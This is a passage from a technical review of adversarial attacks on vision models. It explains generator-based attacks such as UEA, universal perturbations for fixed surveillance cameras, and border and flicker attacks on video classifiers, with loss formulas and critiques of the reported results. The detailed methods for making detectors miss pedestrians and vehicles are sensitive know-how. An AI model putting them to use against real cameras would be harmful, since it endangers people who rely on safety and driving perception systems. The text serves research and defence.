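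On handwritten digits, with the same limit per pixel in every test, the network trained with the full loss fooled the classifier 98.3 percent of the time. The rate was 91.1 percent without the discriminator and 86.2 percent with an ordinary size penalty in place of the hinge. Xiao and colleagues also asked crowd workers whether an original photograph or its altered version looked more realistic. The workers chose the altered one 49.4 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

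In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) got worse results with a discriminator when they trained generators to make universal perturbations. They dropped it and scaled the generator's output to stay within a fixed limit. With changes of at most 10 levels out of 255, a generator that made a new perturbation for each image changed the label on 98.3 percent of photographs for the classifier Inception-v3 and 80.8 percent for VGG-16. The two teams used different images and different targets, so their results don't settle whether a discriminator helps in general.

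### One search for all images

Where PGD searches over the pixels of one image, a generator attack searches over the generator's weights $w$, once for the whole training set:

$$\max_{w} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(\theta,\, G_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $G_w(x_i)$ is the altered version of training image $x_i$, and $L$ and $\theta$ are the target's loss and weights, as before. The theoretical paper *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) treats an attack as a function from images to perturbations and describes AdvGAN as a special case of training a network to approximate the best such function.

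The attacker needs the target's gradients only to train the generator. Xiao and colleagues called this setting "semi-whitebox" because the trained generator works without any access to the target. In their tests, the generator took less than 0.01 seconds to process 1,000 images, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and over three hours for an optimisation-based attack. These times exclude training the generator.

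One drawback of a generator is that it makes a single attempt per image and gets no feedback, while DAG checks the detector after every step and continues until the detector fails on that image. A generator can also learn a pattern that only works on average. One of Baluja and Fischer's networks learned to add nearly the same faint football to every photograph, which is close to a universal perturbation.

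### The four parts of the loss

Three networks take part in training UEA. The generator $G$ takes an image $I$ and outputs an altered image $G(I)$. Its design, an encoder that compresses the image and a decoder that rebuilds it, comes from AdvGAN, as does the design of the discriminator $D$. The third network is a Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone, whose weights stay fixed. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{GAN}} + 0.05\, L_{\text{sim}} + L_{\text{class}} + L_{\text{feat}}$$

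The generator's weights change so as to lower $L$. The discriminator's weights change so as to raise the first term, which is the only one that depends on them:

$$L_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_I\big[\log D(I)\big] + \mathbb{E}_I\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(I))\big)\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}_I$ is the average over training images, and the discriminator $D$ outputs the probability that an image is clean. If $D$ gives an altered image a probability of 0.1, the second term contributes $\log 0.9$, or −0.11. If the generator improves and the probability rises to 0.8, the term contributes $\log 0.2$, or −1.61. The generator therefore lowers the loss by avoiding textures that clean photographs don't have.

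The GAN loss alone would accept any realistic picture. Given a street with three cars, the generator could output a convincing photograph of an empty street. The similarity loss rules this out by penalising the distance between the altered image and the original:

$$L_{\text{sim}} = \mathbb{E}_I\big[\, \|I - G(I)\|_2 \,\big]$$

UEA penalizes large changes to an image but sets no fixed limit $\varepsilon$ on them, so the generator may still make a large change if that lowers the other loss terms enough.

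The class loss is DAG's, with randomly chosen wrong labels, averaged over the training images:

$$L_{\text{class}} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[ \sum_{n} \big( f_{l_n}(t_n) - f_{l'_n}(t_n) \big) \Big]$$

Wei and colleagues used only proposals scoring at least 0.7 for UEA, whereas Xie and colleagues made the proposals for DAG as dense as possible. DAG also leaves a box out of the sum while it is misclassified. UEA's formula keeps every box in, so the generator can keep lowering its loss by raising a wrong label's score further above the correct label's, and the similarity loss has to limit this.

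The class loss causes errors in Faster R-CNN's second stage, which SSD doesn't have. The fourth term attacks the backbone:

$$L_{\text{feat}} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[ \sum_{m} \gamma_m\, \big\| A_m \circ (X_m - R_m) \big\|_2 \Big]$$

$X_m$ is the feature map that the altered image produces at layer $m$ of the backbone. $R_m$ is an array of random numbers of the same shape, which the attacker draws once and keeps throughout training. Minimising the distance between them pushes the features towards noise, so the later layers receive little usable information about the image. Wei and colleagues attacked two layers in the middle of VGG-16, conv3-3 and conv4-2, with $\gamma_m$ set to 0.0001 and 0.0002. The weights are small because each feature map has hundreds of thousands of entries, which makes the distance large.

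$A_m$ is an attention map that concentrates the attack on regions where the detector finds objects, and the circle means entry-by-entry multiplication. To compute the map, the attacker takes the 300 proposals with the highest scores. For each pixel, the attacker adds up the scores of the proposals that cover it and divides by 300. A pixel on a car might lie inside 60 proposals with an average score of 0.9, which gives 60 × 0.9 / 300 = 0.18. A pixel of sky inside three proposals with an average score of 0.5 gets 0.005, so the features over the car get 36 times the weight of those over the sky. Wei and colleagues argued that this weighting also makes the attack harder to see, because changing the background adds little to the attack.

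### How the gradient reaches the generator

Training changes only the weights of the generator and the discriminator, but the class and feature losses come out of the detector. The chain rule connects them. For a generator weight $w$ and the feature loss at one layer,

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{feat}}}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{feat}}}{\partial X_m} \cdot \frac{\partial X_m}{\partial G(I)} \cdot \frac{\partial G(I)}{\partial w}$$

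From left to right, the factors describe how the loss depends on the features, how the features depend on the pixels of the altered image, and how those pixels depend on the generator's weight. The middle factor comes from the frozen detector. DAG computes much the same quantity but stops at the pixels, which it changes directly. UEA continues the calculation back through the generator to the weight.

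Suppose a picture has a single pixel, $x = 0.5$, the generator outputs $x + wx$, and the detector's score for "car" is three times the pixel it receives. When $w$ is 0, the score is 1.5. The score rises by 3 for each unit of the altered pixel, which rises by 0.5 for each unit of $w$, so the gradient is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A training step of size 0.1 moves $w$ to −0.15. The generator now outputs 0.425, and the score falls to 1.275. Given a new picture with $x = 0.8$, the same generator outputs 0.68, which lowers the score from 2.4 to 2.04 without the attacker computing a gradient for that picture.

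The gradient of the similarity loss reaches the generator directly from the pixels, and that of the GAN loss passes through the discriminator. The gradient of the class loss starts at the second-stage logits and runs back through all the preceding layers of Faster R-CNN. The gradient of the feature loss runs through only the first seven or nine of VGG-16's thirteen convolutional layers. Only the attention map makes the feature loss specific to Faster R-CNN, so any detector built on similar early layers is exposed to this loss.

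Wei and colleagues trained the generator on the 5,011 training images of PASCAL VOC 2007 and got the best weights after six passes through the set, which meant processing an image about 30,000 times. DAG averaged 41 iterations per image on a detector with the same backbone, so 30,000 iterations would cover about 730 images, or 24 seconds of video at 30 frames per second. A training step takes more computation than a DAG iteration because it also updates two networks, so the break-even point comes later than that. But an attacker with more than a few minutes of video to alter would probably save computation by training a generator.

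### Results

Wei and colleagues compared UEA with DAG on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test images that Xie and colleagues had used. For video, they used ImageNet VID, a collection of short clips with 30 object classes, and retrained both detectors on its training clips. They did not run DAG on the videos. The table gives mAP on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test set | Detector | Clean | DAG | UEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
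| PASCAL VOC 2007 | Faster R-CNN | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | SSD300 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet VID | Faster R-CNN | 0.43 | not tested | 0.03 |
| ImageNet VID | SSD300 | 0.50 | not tested | 0.06 |

Both attacks used gradients from Faster R-CNN, and on that detector UEA's generator did as much damage in one pass as DAG did with its full search. On SSD300, whose gradients neither attack used, UEA lowered mAP by 0.48 and DAG by 0.04. The reported time per image was 0.01 seconds for UEA and 9.3 seconds for DAG.

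To find the source of the advantage on SSD, Wei and colleagues trained a second generator without the feature loss. It still worked well on Faster R-CNN but had only a limited effect on SSD300. Adding the feature loss made the attack on SSD300 much stronger and left the result on Faster R-CNN about the same, which is good evidence that the feature loss produces the transfer. However, they did not train a generator with the feature loss alone, so the class loss may be unnecessary. They also did not test UEA without the discriminator or the attention map, so the only support for including those two parts is argument and AdvGAN's results with digits.

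Wei and colleagues' visualisation of the conv4 features supports the same explanation. UEA had visibly scrambled the features, and the team concluded that the proposal network in Faster R-CNN could no longer find usable regions. In five sample images altered by UEA, Faster R-CNN returned no boxes, while SSD300 found nothing in three and wrong objects in two. UEA therefore often works as an object-vanishing attack, but its loss doesn't specify that outcome, and the attacker can't choose whether the detector misses objects or reports wrong ones.

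The evidence on visibility is weaker. Wei and colleagues showed four images in which DAG's changes became more obvious as its iterations increased, up to 133 for one picture, while UEA's stayed faint. They did not report the size of the changes. Xie and colleagues had measured an average change of less than one level out of 255 for DAG, so the obvious cases may be unusual. The accuracy figures for the two attacks are also not strictly comparable, because the attacks did not share a limit on the size of the perturbation.

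### Transfer between relatives

Both detectors in these tests use VGG-16 as their backbone, and the feature loss attacks layers that both contain. Wei and colleagues trained the detectors separately, so the weights in those layers aren't identical, but both designs normally start from a copy of VGG-16 already trained on ImageNet photographs. The drop from 0.68 to 0.20 therefore shows transfer between detectors with similar backbones. Wei and colleagues expected UEA to work on a large class of detectors because most have a backbone, but a test on two detectors that share one doesn't establish that.

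Earlier results with classifiers suggest caution, because perturbations transferred less well between networks with different designs. Poursaeed and colleagues trained a generator to produce a universal perturbation against VGG-16. It changed the label on 93.9 percent of images for VGG-16 and 89.6 percent for VGG-19, a larger network of similar design, but on only 52.2 percent for ResNet-152, which has a different design. A perturbation made for ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 only 31.9 percent of the time.

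*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports the same pattern for newer detectors. An attack built on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone lowered that detector from 30.2 to 0.18 mAP. An attack built on a Mask R-CNN, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, lowered the Faster R-CNN to 8.8 mAP when both had the same backbone. Transfer was weaker between models with different architectures. The paper concludes that the backbone matters more for transfer than the task does. This agrees with the idea behind UEA's feature loss, but it also means UEA is likely to transfer less well to detectors with other backbones.

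The loss also affects how well an attack transfers. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) built an attack from loss functions inside DETR. It transferred well to other versions of DETR but poorly to Faster R-CNN, which the paper attributes to the difference between the two detectors' losses. UEA's class loss has the same weakness, and Wei and colleagues added the feature loss to get around it.

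They did consider a detector with another backbone, R-FCN with ResNet-101, which scores 0.73 on clean ImageNet VID clips. They left it out on the grounds that they were measuring the drop in mAP and not the quality of the detector, and they predicted that more advanced detectors would show an even larger drop. That experiment would have tested whether UEA transfers beyond VGG-16, and without it the prediction has little support. (Transfer between unrelated detectors is a larger subject, and surrogate models and queries both bear on it.)

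### From images to video

UEA's generator alters each video frame without using the frames before or after it, and in the tests the detector also processed each frame separately. The falls to 0.03 and 0.06 mAP therefore apply to frame-by-frame detection. SSD300's mAP fell proportionally more on video than on still images, where it was still 0.20 after the attack, and Wei and colleagues don't explain the difference.

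They argued that detectors that combine frames would fail too. Such detectors rely on an image detector, and those that save time by using key frames were no more accurate than running the image detector on every frame. The argument is plausible for key-frame designs. If the attacker alters every frame, the key frames are altered too, and methods such as Deep Feature Flow carry the damaged features forward to the frames between them.

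The argument is weaker for detectors that merge information from several frames. Flow-guided feature aggregation, one of the methods Wei and colleagues discuss, aligns the feature maps of neighbouring frames and averages them, which made it more accurate than frame-by-frame detection but required more computation. Averaging could cancel part of the damage if it differs from frame to frame, but not if it is similar in every frame.

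UEA could produce either result. Its random target $R_m$ is the same for all images, which pushes every frame's features in a similar direction. But the target is tied to positions in the picture, and the aggregation step shifts features to follow moving objects. For a fast-moving car, the perturbed features from different frames would therefore no longer align. Wei and colleagues argued the point without measuring it, and a test on one aggregating detector would have helped.

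### How fast it is

Wei and colleagues reported that their attack took 0.01 seconds per still image, and that a 100-frame video would therefore take one second. Their table of video results lists 0.3 seconds. They define the measure as seconds per image or frame, which would mean a video frame takes thirty times as long as a still image, and they don't explain the difference. The 0.3 seconds may instead cover one second of video, since most of the clips run at 25 or 30 frames per second. Larger frames could also account for part of the gap.

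The difference determines whether UEA could attack a live camera. At 30 frames per second, the attacker has 0.033 seconds per frame. A generator that takes 0.01 seconds per frame keeps up easily, but one that takes 0.3 seconds needs nine seconds to process each second of video. Chow and colleagues measured 0.17 seconds for UEA, which is also too slow. By their timings, UEA is about 47 times faster than DAG, compared with 930 times in the original paper.

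The speed of other generators varies as much. On the same model of graphics card, Poursaeed and colleagues' generators took 0.28 milliseconds per photograph when attacking Inception-v3, but 133 or 336 milliseconds, depending on the generator's design, for street scenes of 1024 by 512 pixels. A generator's speed is therefore hard to judge without knowing the frame size and the hardware. A trained generator is certainly faster than a search for each image, but it remains unclear whether UEA could run in real time in 2018.

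### Generators and diffusion models since 2019

Few researchers followed UEA with trained generators that alter whole images to fool detectors. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) divides attacks on detectors into those based on optimisation and those based on GANs, citing Wei and colleagues for the GAN group, and uses optimisation for its own method. *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (2026) lists generators among the techniques that work widely against classifiers but remain largely unexplored for detection and segmentation.

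Most of the progress has therefore been in attacks on classifiers. AdvGAN's generator starts from the image. *AdvGAN++* (2019) also uses latent features, the internal numbers a network computes from the image, which it argues are easier to disturb. It reports higher success rates than AdvGAN. *AIM* (2025) guides the generator with a second image. To make a classifier predict a chosen class, the attacker supplies a picture of that class, and a small added module feeds its content into the generator. *AIM* reports better transfer than earlier methods for attacks that aim at a chosen label, and matches the best of them for attacks that accept any wrong label.

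The balance that Baluja and Fischer set with $\beta$ still matters in recent work. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) trains a network once against a frozen surrogate model to attack classifiers that decide whether a whole picture is real or computer-generated, rather than object detectors. With a small value of one weight in the loss, the attack succeeded on nearly 99 percent of validation images by the third pass through the training data, but with larger values it levelled off at around 82 percent. Image quality could keep improving after the success rate had stopped rising, so an attacker has reason to keep training.

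Diffusion models can also generate adversarial images. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. Latent versions do this on a compressed description of the picture instead of its pixels. An attacker can change the compressed description and use the model to turn it back into an image. The result tends to differ from the original in texture and small details, which are less conspicuous than added noise. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation* (2025) credits DiffAttack with being the first method to do this and reports that it improved both stealth and transfer to classifiers the attacker had no access to.

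The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes four recent latent-diffusion attacks on object detectors, including YOLO models, Faster R-CNN and DETR. Several produce patches, including one designed for printing. The attack by Wang and colleagues is closer to UEA because it alters the whole image. It starts from the input image and changes its latent representation slightly at each diffusion step until the finished image evades the detector. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) trains a generator and a discriminator together against a detector, as in UEA, but the output is a poster for a road surface.

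Making an attack harder to see can make it transfer less well to other models. *AdvAD* (2025) borrows the gradual structure of diffusion to attack classifiers, and using more steps had both effects. In one setting with 1,000 steps, it fooled a ResNet-50 classifier 98.6 percent of the time with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 53.27 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about half a level out of 255. The paper reports a better combination of stealth and transfer than other attacks of its kind, though the trade-off remains.

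Diffusion attacks also tend to lose the efficiency that made UEA attractive for video. A diffusion model usually needs many passes for one image, and an attacker who uses the detector's gradient to guide those passes must again run a separate search for each frame. None of these sources compares a diffusion attack with UEA on the same detector, so it is hard to say how much stealthier the extra computation makes the attack.

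Someone who controls the video feed may not need an adversarial example. In *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026) removed people and vehicles from the footage of a fixed camera at a road junction. Their program finds each object with an ordinary detector, finds the most recent frame in which that spot was empty, and pastes in the old background with blended edges. This cut the detections of a YOLO-based detector by up to 97.59 percent and took 0.074 to 0.172 seconds per frame.

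Unlike UEA, the method uses no gradients and needs no training against the target, so the attacker doesn't have to know which detector is in use. Hasan and colleagues chose copying because they considered deep networks that fill in missing background too slow for live video. But the method hides the pedestrian from human viewers too, whereas an adversarial image leaves her visible to them. It also needs a nearly still camera and an earlier view of the empty spot, so it can't remove a car that has been parked there since the recording began.

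## One perturbation for every frame of a fixed camera (2025)

UEA runs its generator once per frame. An attacker can avoid this per-frame computation by adding a universal perturbation, one fixed array of pixel changes, to every frame. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in 2017 that a single such array can fool an image classifier on most images. In *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025) built these arrays for footage from fixed cameras, aiming to make the detector miss every object it would otherwise detect.

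### Why one pattern can serve for many frames

*Data-Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-Box Attack* (2021) offers an explanation, drawn from classifiers, for why one pattern can work on thousands of different pictures. A classifier's average logits over many perturbed images are roughly proportional to its logits for the perturbation alone, so the network responds mainly to the pattern and less to the photograph underneath.

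A detector poses a harder problem because the pattern has to work wherever an object appears. Still, researchers had built universal perturbations for detectors before 2025. *Towards Cross-task Universal Perturbation against Black-box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* attacked YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on still images. *TOG*, git-disl's code page for the attacks of Chow and colleagues, lists a universal version alongside the image-by-image ones. Jacob and colleagues credit Li, Zhang and Huang (2021) with showing that one perturbation can make a detector fail on most frames of a video.

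Universal perturbations suit video for three reasons. First, once the pattern has been computed, attacking a frame takes one addition per pixel value, which any camera hardware can do at full speed. Second, the pattern is the same in every frame. A frame-by-frame attack produces different noise each time, and a viewer may notice it shimmering on a motionless wall. Third, the attacker doesn't need to know what the next frame will contain, so they can compute the pattern before the camera is switched on.

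The attacker still has to get the pattern into the video. *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems* describes a hardware device that sits between a USB camera and the detector and adds a universal perturbation to the images passing through. Such a small device can store one array and add it to every frame, but it could not run DAG on each one.

### The loss

Jacob and colleagues attack Mask R-CNN, which outputs a box and a mask (the set of pixels the object covers) for each object. They run the detector on the clean frames and keep every object whose confidence score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. In each frame, the pixels covered by these objects' masks form the foreground $\mathcal{F}$, and the remaining pixels form the background $\mathcal{B}$. The detector's output on the clean frames therefore serves as the ground truth, as in AFOG.

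The loss has three terms:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \alpha L_{\text{fg}} + \beta L_{\text{bg}} + \gamma L_{\text{conf}}$$

$L_{\text{fg}}$ is the average cross-entropy over the foreground pixels. It grows as the network becomes less certain that those pixels belong to an object, so maximising it erases the objects' masks. $L_{\text{bg}}$ is the same average over the background pixels, and $L_{\text{conf}}$ is the sum of all confidence scores above $\tau$.

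The signs of two terms in the loss are puzzling. Jacob and colleagues introduce the confidence term to make the detector less confident, but they add it to a loss that the attack maximises, which would reward higher scores. The background term has a similar problem, since maximising it rewards masks in places where the detector had found nothing. A negative $\gamma$ would fix the first problem and a small or negative $\beta$ the second, but the paper gives no values for the three weights. Anyone repeating the attack would need to check the released code rather than rely on the formula.

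The attack averages the loss over the $B$ frames of a clip and subtracts a penalty on the perturbation. Written as a minimisation, with both signs reversed, this is

$$\min_{\delta} \; -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} L_{\text{total}}(x_b + \delta) \;+\; \sum_{c} \Big( \lambda_1 \|\delta^c\|_* + \frac{\lambda_2}{2} \|\delta^c\|_F^2 \Big)$$

The perturbation is universal because the same $\delta$ appears in every term of the average. Suppose that brightening one pixel by one level would raise the loss by 0.6 in the first frame and 0.4 in the second, and lower it by 0.1 in the third. The average gradient is 0.3, so the attacker brightens the pixel in all three frames, even though this slightly lowers the loss in the third.

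In the penalty, $\delta^c$ is the perturbation in one colour channel, a matrix with one entry per pixel. The Frobenius norm $\|\delta^c\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, limits the overall strength of the perturbation. The other part, $\|\delta^c\|_*$, is the nuclear norm.

### The nuclear norm

Any matrix can be written as a weighted sum of patterns, each of which is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. If the columns all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the same is true of the rows, the weights are the matrix's singular values. The rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero, and the nuclear norm is their sum.

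Take two perturbations of a picture with 4 by 4 pixels:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The vertical stripe $A$ and the diagonal line $D$ each raise four pixels by 1, so both have a Frobenius norm of 2. The stripe is a single pattern, the column (1, 1, 1, 1) times the row (1, 0, 0, 0). The column has length 2 and the row has length 1, so the only nonzero singular value is 2 and the nuclear norm is 2. The diagonal line needs four patterns, each with a singular value of 1, so its nuclear norm is 4. Raising all sixteen pixels by 0.5 also gives a nuclear norm of 2, even though it changes four times as many pixels as the stripe.

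A penalty on the nuclear norm therefore favours bands, stripes and grids that run across the picture. It discourages irregular shapes, such as the outline of a walking person, which would need many patterns.

Jacob and colleagues argue that penalising the perturbation's rank pushes the change into the background. They take the idea from robust principal component analysis, which separates a video into a still background and moving objects. In that method, each frame becomes one column of a large matrix. The background is nearly the same in every column, so it has a low rank, and the moving objects are left as a sparse remainder. The parallel is loose because Jacob and colleagues penalise the rank of a single perturbation, not of a stack of frames.

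Averaging over frames probably helps keep the pattern off people. A pedestrian covers a given patch of pavement for a few seconds, while the kerb and the wall behind it stay in place. A change fitted to the pedestrian's position in one frame therefore raises the average loss very little, and the penalty discourages that change if its shape is irregular. But a low rank doesn't keep the pattern off people, because a plain rectangle has rank 1 wherever it lies, and stripes across the whole picture also cross the ground that people walk on.

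The evidence for the claim about the background is visual. In the example frames, an attack that penalises the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of absolute changes) leaves flickering noise that trails moving objects, while the nuclear-norm attack leaves a regular pattern. A fixed perturbation cannot follow moving objects, so the $\ell_1$ noise must have changed from frame to frame. Part of the difference may therefore come from using one pattern for all frames rather than from the nuclear norm. Jacob and colleagues do not report what share of the change falls on the background.

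### The update

Ordinary gradient steps handle the nuclear norm poorly because they tend to leave many small, nonzero singular values. Jacob and colleagues instead adapted a method called adaptive optimistic exponentiated gradient descent (AO-Exp), which works on the singular values directly.

At iteration $t$ the attacker computes the gradient $g_t$, averaged over all frames, and adds $(t+1)\,g_t + t\,(g_t - g_{t-1})$ to a running matrix for each colour channel. The first term follows the current gradient. The second extrapolates its latest change, on the assumption that the gradient will keep changing in the same way, which is why the method is called optimistic. The steps become smaller when successive gradients differ a lot.

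The attacker then splits the running matrix into its patterns, subtracts $\lambda_1$ from each singular value and sets any negative result to zero. With $\lambda_1$ at 0.1, singular values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.06 become 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so the weakest pattern disappears. An approximately exponential formula turns the remaining values into new strengths, which favours the strong patterns, while $\lambda_2$ limits their growth. The perturbation is a weighted average of the results so far, with more weight on the later ones. A low-rank variant keeps only the strongest pattern from each iteration.

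### Results on three sets of cameras

Jacob and Shao work at Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, and one use they have in mind is a camera that watches for workers near machines. Their tests used public footage of people and streets:

- PETS 2009, a surveillance benchmark, with seven camera views of about 795 frames each at 7 frames per second
- EPFL-RLC, with three high-definition views of a university building at 60 frames per second
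- 15 clips from a webcam above a street junction in Coldwater, Michigan, reduced to 960 by 440 pixels

They compared AO-Exp with two earlier low-rank attacks, which they adapted to produce universal perturbations. Low-rank PGD represents the perturbation as the product of two thin matrices and updates each by its gradient. They ran it at 10, 50 and 100 percent of the full rank. The other attack, from *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* (2021), limits a nuclear norm and was designed for image classifiers. On ImageNet photographs, PGD's perturbations were at least 50 percent larger than Frank-Wolfe's in $\ell_2$ norm, and they changed more abruptly from pixel to pixel.

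The main measure is the box ratio, the number of boxes on the attacked clip divided by the number on the clean clip. A ratio of 0 means no boxes remain. The table gives averages over the views or clips in each set.

| Attack | PETS: box ratio | PETS: nuclear norm | Webcam: box ratio | Webcam: nuclear norm | EPFL-RLC: nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank-Wolfe | 1.04 | 36.5 | 0.82 | 39.4 | 37.5 |
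| Low-rank PGD, 10% | 0.94 | 39.6 | 0.48 | 36.1 | 31.6 |
| Low-rank PGD, 50% | 0.67 | 60.9 | 0.41 | 65.2 | 42.8 |
| Low-rank PGD, 100% | 0.63 | 60.3 | 0.34 | 67.9 | 43.5 |
| AO-Exp | 0.06 | 41.3 | 0.19 | 37.9 | 27.5 |
| AO-Exp, strongest pattern only | 0.45 | 17.7 | 0.42 | 14.3 | 4.7 |

AO-Exp left 6 percent of the boxes on PETS, while the best earlier attack left 63 percent. On the webcam, AO-Exp left 19 percent and the earlier attack left 34 percent, though the earlier attack's results varied considerably between clips, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Jacob and colleagues report that AO-Exp also had the lowest box ratio on EPFL-RLC.

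The paper describes the nuclear norm of its perturbations as minimal, but for the full version of AO-Exp this holds only on EPFL-RLC. On PETS, the Frank-Wolfe attack and the 10 percent version of PGD had slightly lower norms, though they removed hardly any boxes. The low-rank variant had by far the lowest norm everywhere. It removed more than half the boxes on PETS and the webcam, which is a lot for such a simple pattern, but two versions of PGD removed slightly more on the webcam.

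Part of AO-Exp's lead could come from the settings. Jacob and colleagues gave AO-Exp and PGD 100 iterations but the Frank-Wolfe attack only 30, and they chose AO-Exp's penalties separately for each dataset, with $\lambda_1$ at 0.1 on PETS and 0.75 on EPFL-RLC. They acknowledge that the attack is sensitive to these values, so an attacker with a new camera would have to tune them again. They claim that AO-Exp needs less computation than earlier nuclear-norm attacks, but their results table contains no running times.

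The box ratio has a weakness too, because false boxes can hide the removal of real ones. If an attack removes nine of ten real boxes and adds five false ones, the ratio is 0.6. The researchers therefore also added up the IoU between clean and attacked boxes. A false box that overlaps no clean box adds nothing to this sum. With a ratio as low as 0.06, false boxes can't be hiding many removals, and AO-Exp clearly works as an object-vanishing attack on the PETS clips.

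### Does the pattern work on tomorrow's footage?

The formula averages over all the frames of a clip, and Jacob and colleagues measured the result on the whole clip and describe no frames held back for testing. Their results therefore show that one pattern can hide most objects in a recording the attacker already has. A live attack would need the pattern to keep working on later footage, with different light and different people, and the results do not show that it would.

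Whether the pattern works on new frames matters more because the search takes so much computation. If every frame enters the average, one PETS view takes 795 × 100 = 79,500 gradient computations. TOG, which uses 10 iterations per frame, would need 7,950 for the same clip. The universal pattern starts to save computation only if it keeps working over about ten times as much video, or 19 minutes at 7 frames per second. That is a short time for a camera that films the same yard every day. Searching on the first half of each clip and testing on the second would have been an easy way to check whether the pattern carries over.

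Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that the method's reliance on a fixed camera is a limitation. When a camera turns, the pattern stays at the same pixels while the street moves beneath it, so the attacker can no longer fit it to a particular kerb or wall. The attack is also white-box and was tested only on Mask R-CNN, a 2017 design that processes each frame separately, so its effect on other detectors is unknown.

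An attacker may have neither the target's weights nor suitable footage. In *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2023) built universal perturbations for video models using only still images and models trained on images. However, they attacked video analysis systems rather than object detectors on a fixed camera.

### Few frames, extra frames, borders and flicker

Most other ways to spread a change over time come from research on video classifiers, which take in a whole clip and return one label, such as "bench press". A change in one part of the clip can change that label, so the attacker doesn't have to alter every frame.

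The simplest option is to change only a few frames. In *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019) credit Wei, Zhu and Su (2018) with showing that such sparse perturbations can fool video classifiers. They add that the method is poorly suited to universal attacks, because a perturbation of so few frames must be large to work on many videos, and often fails if its size is limited.

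Chen and colleagues left the original frames unchanged and perturbed only new frames added at the end, which were black with the words "thanks for watching". Their basic test extended a clip of 24 frames by two adversarial frames and two more frames from the original video. Against a classifier called I3D-ResNet, this changed the label on all the test clips from UCF-101, a collection of videos of human actions. Perturbing the original frames also changed every label, but the average change was 0.22, compared with 0.05 for the new frames. The method was a little weaker on some models, such as C3D, which it fooled on 97.3 percent of clips, compared with 99.5 percent for the ordinary attack. Chen and colleagues think the method works because the shared closing frames make the videos look more alike to the classifier, so a smaller perturbation is enough to change the label.

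A border also leaves the content intact. Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, trained one coloured border to surround every image of every clip. The attacker they had in mind uploads forbidden videos and wants to get past a website's filter without spoiling the picture. On UCF-101, a border 4 pixels wide lowered a classifier's accuracy from 85.95 to 2.05 percent. A black border of the same width left it at 84.59 percent and random noise at 79.74, so the trained pattern caused most of the drop, not the change in size. The clips measured only 112 by 112 pixels, however, so the border made up about 13 percent of the enlarged picture. With a 1-pixel border, accuracy was still 65.77 percent.

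Flicker, which a fixed pattern avoids, can also be the attack. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks* (2021) changes the colour of the whole frame from moment to moment, as an unsteady lamp would. One version works on many videos, and the attacker can start it at any time. The paper also demonstrates the attack over the air, with the flicker reaching the classifier through a camera instead of a file.

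These tests of appended frames, borders and flicker all used video classifiers, and the results don't carry over directly to detectors. If a detector processes each frame separately, a perturbed closing frame has no effect on the frames before it, and a sparse attack hides a pedestrian only in the frames it changes. A border or flicker changes every frame, but the border is far from most objects, and a detector has to locate each object, whereas a classifier gives one answer for the whole clip. The results on Mask R-CNN, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN give better support for using whole-frame universal perturbations against detectors.

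### Detectors that pool several frames

Some detectors combine features from neighbouring frames before predicting boxes. This makes sparse attacks possible again, because altering one frame affects the output for others. Suppose a detector averages the features of the current frame and the three before it. An attack that shifts the features of one frame by 1 shifts the average by 0.25, but the shift lasts for four frames. Whether a shift of 0.25 is enough to hide an object depends on how far the object's score is above the detection threshold.

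A fixed perturbation isn't diluted this way on parked cars and people standing still, because the same part of the pattern covers them in every frame. On moving objects, some of the effect may cancel, as it may with UEA.

Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection*, tested whether access to earlier frames protects a detector. They tried two universal attacks on networks for autonomous driving: faint noise over the whole image and a patch confined to one region. They computed both using PGD with full access to the model, and concluded that these networks are also vulnerable. Jacob and colleagues did not test a detector that pools frames, and they left object tracking, which links boxes from one frame to the next, to future work.

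## Attacks on tracking and on processing time

A self-driving car or a security system usually passes the detector's boxes to a multi-object tracker rather than acting on a single frame. The tracker links boxes from frame to frame into tracks, each with an identity, a position and a velocity. In a car, the planning software uses these tracks to predict where other road users will go. The tracker compensates for many of the detector's errors, including some that an attacker causes. But an attacker can exploit the tracker to give an object a false velocity, or can add so many false boxes that the results arrive late.

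### How a tracker links boxes

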